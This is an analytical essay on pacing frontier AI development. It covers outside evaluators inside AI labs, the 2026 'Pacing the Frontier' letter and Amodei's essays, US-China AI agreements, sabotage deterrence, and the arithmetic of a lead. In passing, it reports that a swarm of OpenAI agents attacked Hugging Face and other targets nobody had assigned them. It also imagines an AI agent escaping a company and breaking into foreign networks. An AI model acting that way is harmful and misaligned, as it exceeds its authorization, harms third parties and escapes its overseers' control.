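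Computing power shows what a country could build, but learning what it has built requires looking inside its companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, as banking supervisors sometimes have. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have, and this proposal addresses that problem.

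Anthropic and then OpenAI promised such access, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully provided it, because even companies with good intentions have trade secrets to protect. They would have much more to fear from a rival government's inspector, who might leave with their methods. The inspectors at the Soviet missile factory could count missiles without learning how to make one, but an AI evaluator who sees enough to judge a model may also learn how to copy it.

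### Pacing and its critics

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it within days. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. They were worried mainly about AI that does AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no company thought it could risk slowing down alone.

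Amodei's essay followed in September. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

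A second essay, on 30 November, turned this into principles for American law. Companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and outside evaluation, by government agencies or licensed testers, would become compulsory. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or deployment if capabilities passed certain thresholds without better safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

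Anthropic has taken some of these steps itself. It delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also plans to try its own waiting period of only 14 days. The delay looks like one of Osgood's small steps, since Anthropic announced it and did not make it depend on a rival's response. It is weaker than Kennedy's halt in testing because competitors cannot yet verify when the training starts.

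David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that they were alone at the frontier and needed no one's permission. In the same post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. He also said that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, was too close to Anthropic's staff and investors to be independent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

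Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down. But if each company fears that the other will press on, telling both that they are free to slow down does not help, and an agreement between them might be illegal. His suspicion of a cartel is also reasonable, because two firms that agree to release better products more slowly would look much the same whether they feared their models or competition. Public rules and evaluators whom neither firm pays would make it easier to tell which they feared. Beijing would be even harder to convince that an American evaluator was independent.

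He also said that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* quotes him telling CBS News the next day that if the United States paused all development, "they will race ahead". This is a better argument against a full pause than against a slowdown by two companies that are well ahead. Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence.

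Amodei's plan could itself provoke China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wants to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end its remote use of data centres, and stop its companies from copying American models. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which called the first essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Chinese readers could object without misunderstanding Amodei, because the measures that would make Americans feel safe enough to slow down are the same ones China has been responding to since 2022.

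Goldstein and Salib (2026) conclude in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. They want the United States to threaten to restrict trade if China refuses a mutual pacing deal. The threat might work, but China can restrict trade too, as it did with rare earths in 2025.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites this as a precedent for cooperation between rivals. The promise was easy to keep because neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. Each can therefore expect the other to comply, even though neither can inspect the other's command system.

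The agreements of 2026 mostly concern communication. Bessent hoped that the incident channel and the dialogue planned in September would help the two governments agree on which dangers mattered most, such as uncontrollable agents or criminal hackers. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him in November as also expecting the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

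The incident channel could prevent some misreadings. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks, a prompt call might keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But the caller has to be willing to admit a failure. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), note that reporting a failure benefits everyone else but harms whoever reports it and may show attackers a weakness. They still think such narrow cooperation is worthwhile because it requires neither trust nor a slowdown.

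At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi promised to keep humans involved in major military actions, which goes further than the 2024 statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor this or decided which actions are major. The promise will be harder to keep than the nuclear one, because an army may gain from faster decisions in an ordinary battle.

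None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or requires it to show the other anything. Trump seems to prefer this. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a remedy in *Superintelligence Strategy* that does not need an agreement. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it. It would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Since every government could expect this, none would gain from a bid for dominance. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and thought it already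 existed. To make it more stable, they recommended building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance which projects would provoke which response.

Katzke and Futerman had already described the same danger as a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let one country neutralize its rivals' nuclear deterrents, as many supporters of racing assume, those rivals have a motive to attack before it is finished. They might hope to keep the war small by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. A country could race without this risk only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves.

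The main objection to threatening sabotage is that a mistaken estimate could start a war. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, which is hard to miss, but a government that relies on sabotage has to judge whether an unfinished project is about to succeed. Suppose that in 1,000 such assessments, the rival is close to a decisive capability in 50. Intelligence agencies recognise 45 of these, but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other 950, which makes 95. If the government attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks (95 out of 140) would hit a country that was not close to success. Actual warnings about AI might be less reliable, because an ordinary release can easily look like a major advance.

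Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that governments would begin with small, deniable acts and stop if they turned out to be wrong. Sabotage has sometimes stayed small. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely believed to be the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed around a thousand Iranian centrifuges by 2010 without starting a war, though it delayed the Iranian programme rather than ending it. But Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to put far more people and money into a secret bomb programme. A country that expects sabotage has a similar reason to hide its AI work, and its rival then has to guess even more.

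The threat also discourages the openness that would make it safer. A government that wants to show it is not close to superintelligence has to reveal its progress and its data centres, and the rival could use that information to choose targets.

### The case for keeping a lead

A country with a lead doesn't have to know whether its rival is honest, and people who prefer to stay ahead can point to the Soviet biological programme. The United States gave up biological weapons, signed a treaty and destroyed its stocks, while the Soviet Union secretly built more. The United States could take that risk because it still had nuclear weapons. If superintelligence is as powerful as its builders expect, a country that held back while its rival cheated might have nothing comparable to rely on.

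A lead may also allow the side that holds it to be more cautious. Amodei wants stricter export controls because he thinks they would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. Fist and colleagues add that a longer lead would strengthen the American position in negotiations.

If the leader in an AI race slows down and its rival does not, the extra time the leader can gain for safety work before the rival catches up equals its original lead, however much it slows. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 16 months, during which the United States makes eight months' worth of progress, so the United States has gained eight extra months for safety work. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 32 months, but the gain is still eight months.

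By most current estimates, the United States' lead is therefore too short for it to take Amodei's extra year or two alone. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he accepts this limit. But Chinese companies would probably slow down too, since they learn partly from American models. If China's speed fell to three-quarters while America's fell to half, the eight-month lead would last 32 months, 16 more than America would need to make the same progress at full speed. Stricter controls on chips and copying could have the same effect, which is the best argument for combining them with pacing.

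As Rendall and colleagues pointed out, this works only if the government uses its lead for safety. Trump has ruled out slowing down, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. If the government treats any narrowing as a defeat, a two-year lead will make it no more cautious than a two-month one. Private companies can still use some of the lead for safety, as Anthropic has done with its six weeks.

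Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China has so far responded to a moderate US lead in commercial models by building its own chips. A lead that seemed about to become permanent could frighten it into a crash programme or, in Katzke and Futerman's scenario, an attack. A lead is therefore safest when it is large enough to allow caution and the rival does not believe it will be used for domination, so the leader still has to reassure its rival.

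The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. If a country slowed to half speed believing it was 18 months ahead, as Trump has suggested the United States may be, it would expect its rival to take three years to catch up. If its lead were actually seven months, the rival would catch up in 14 months.
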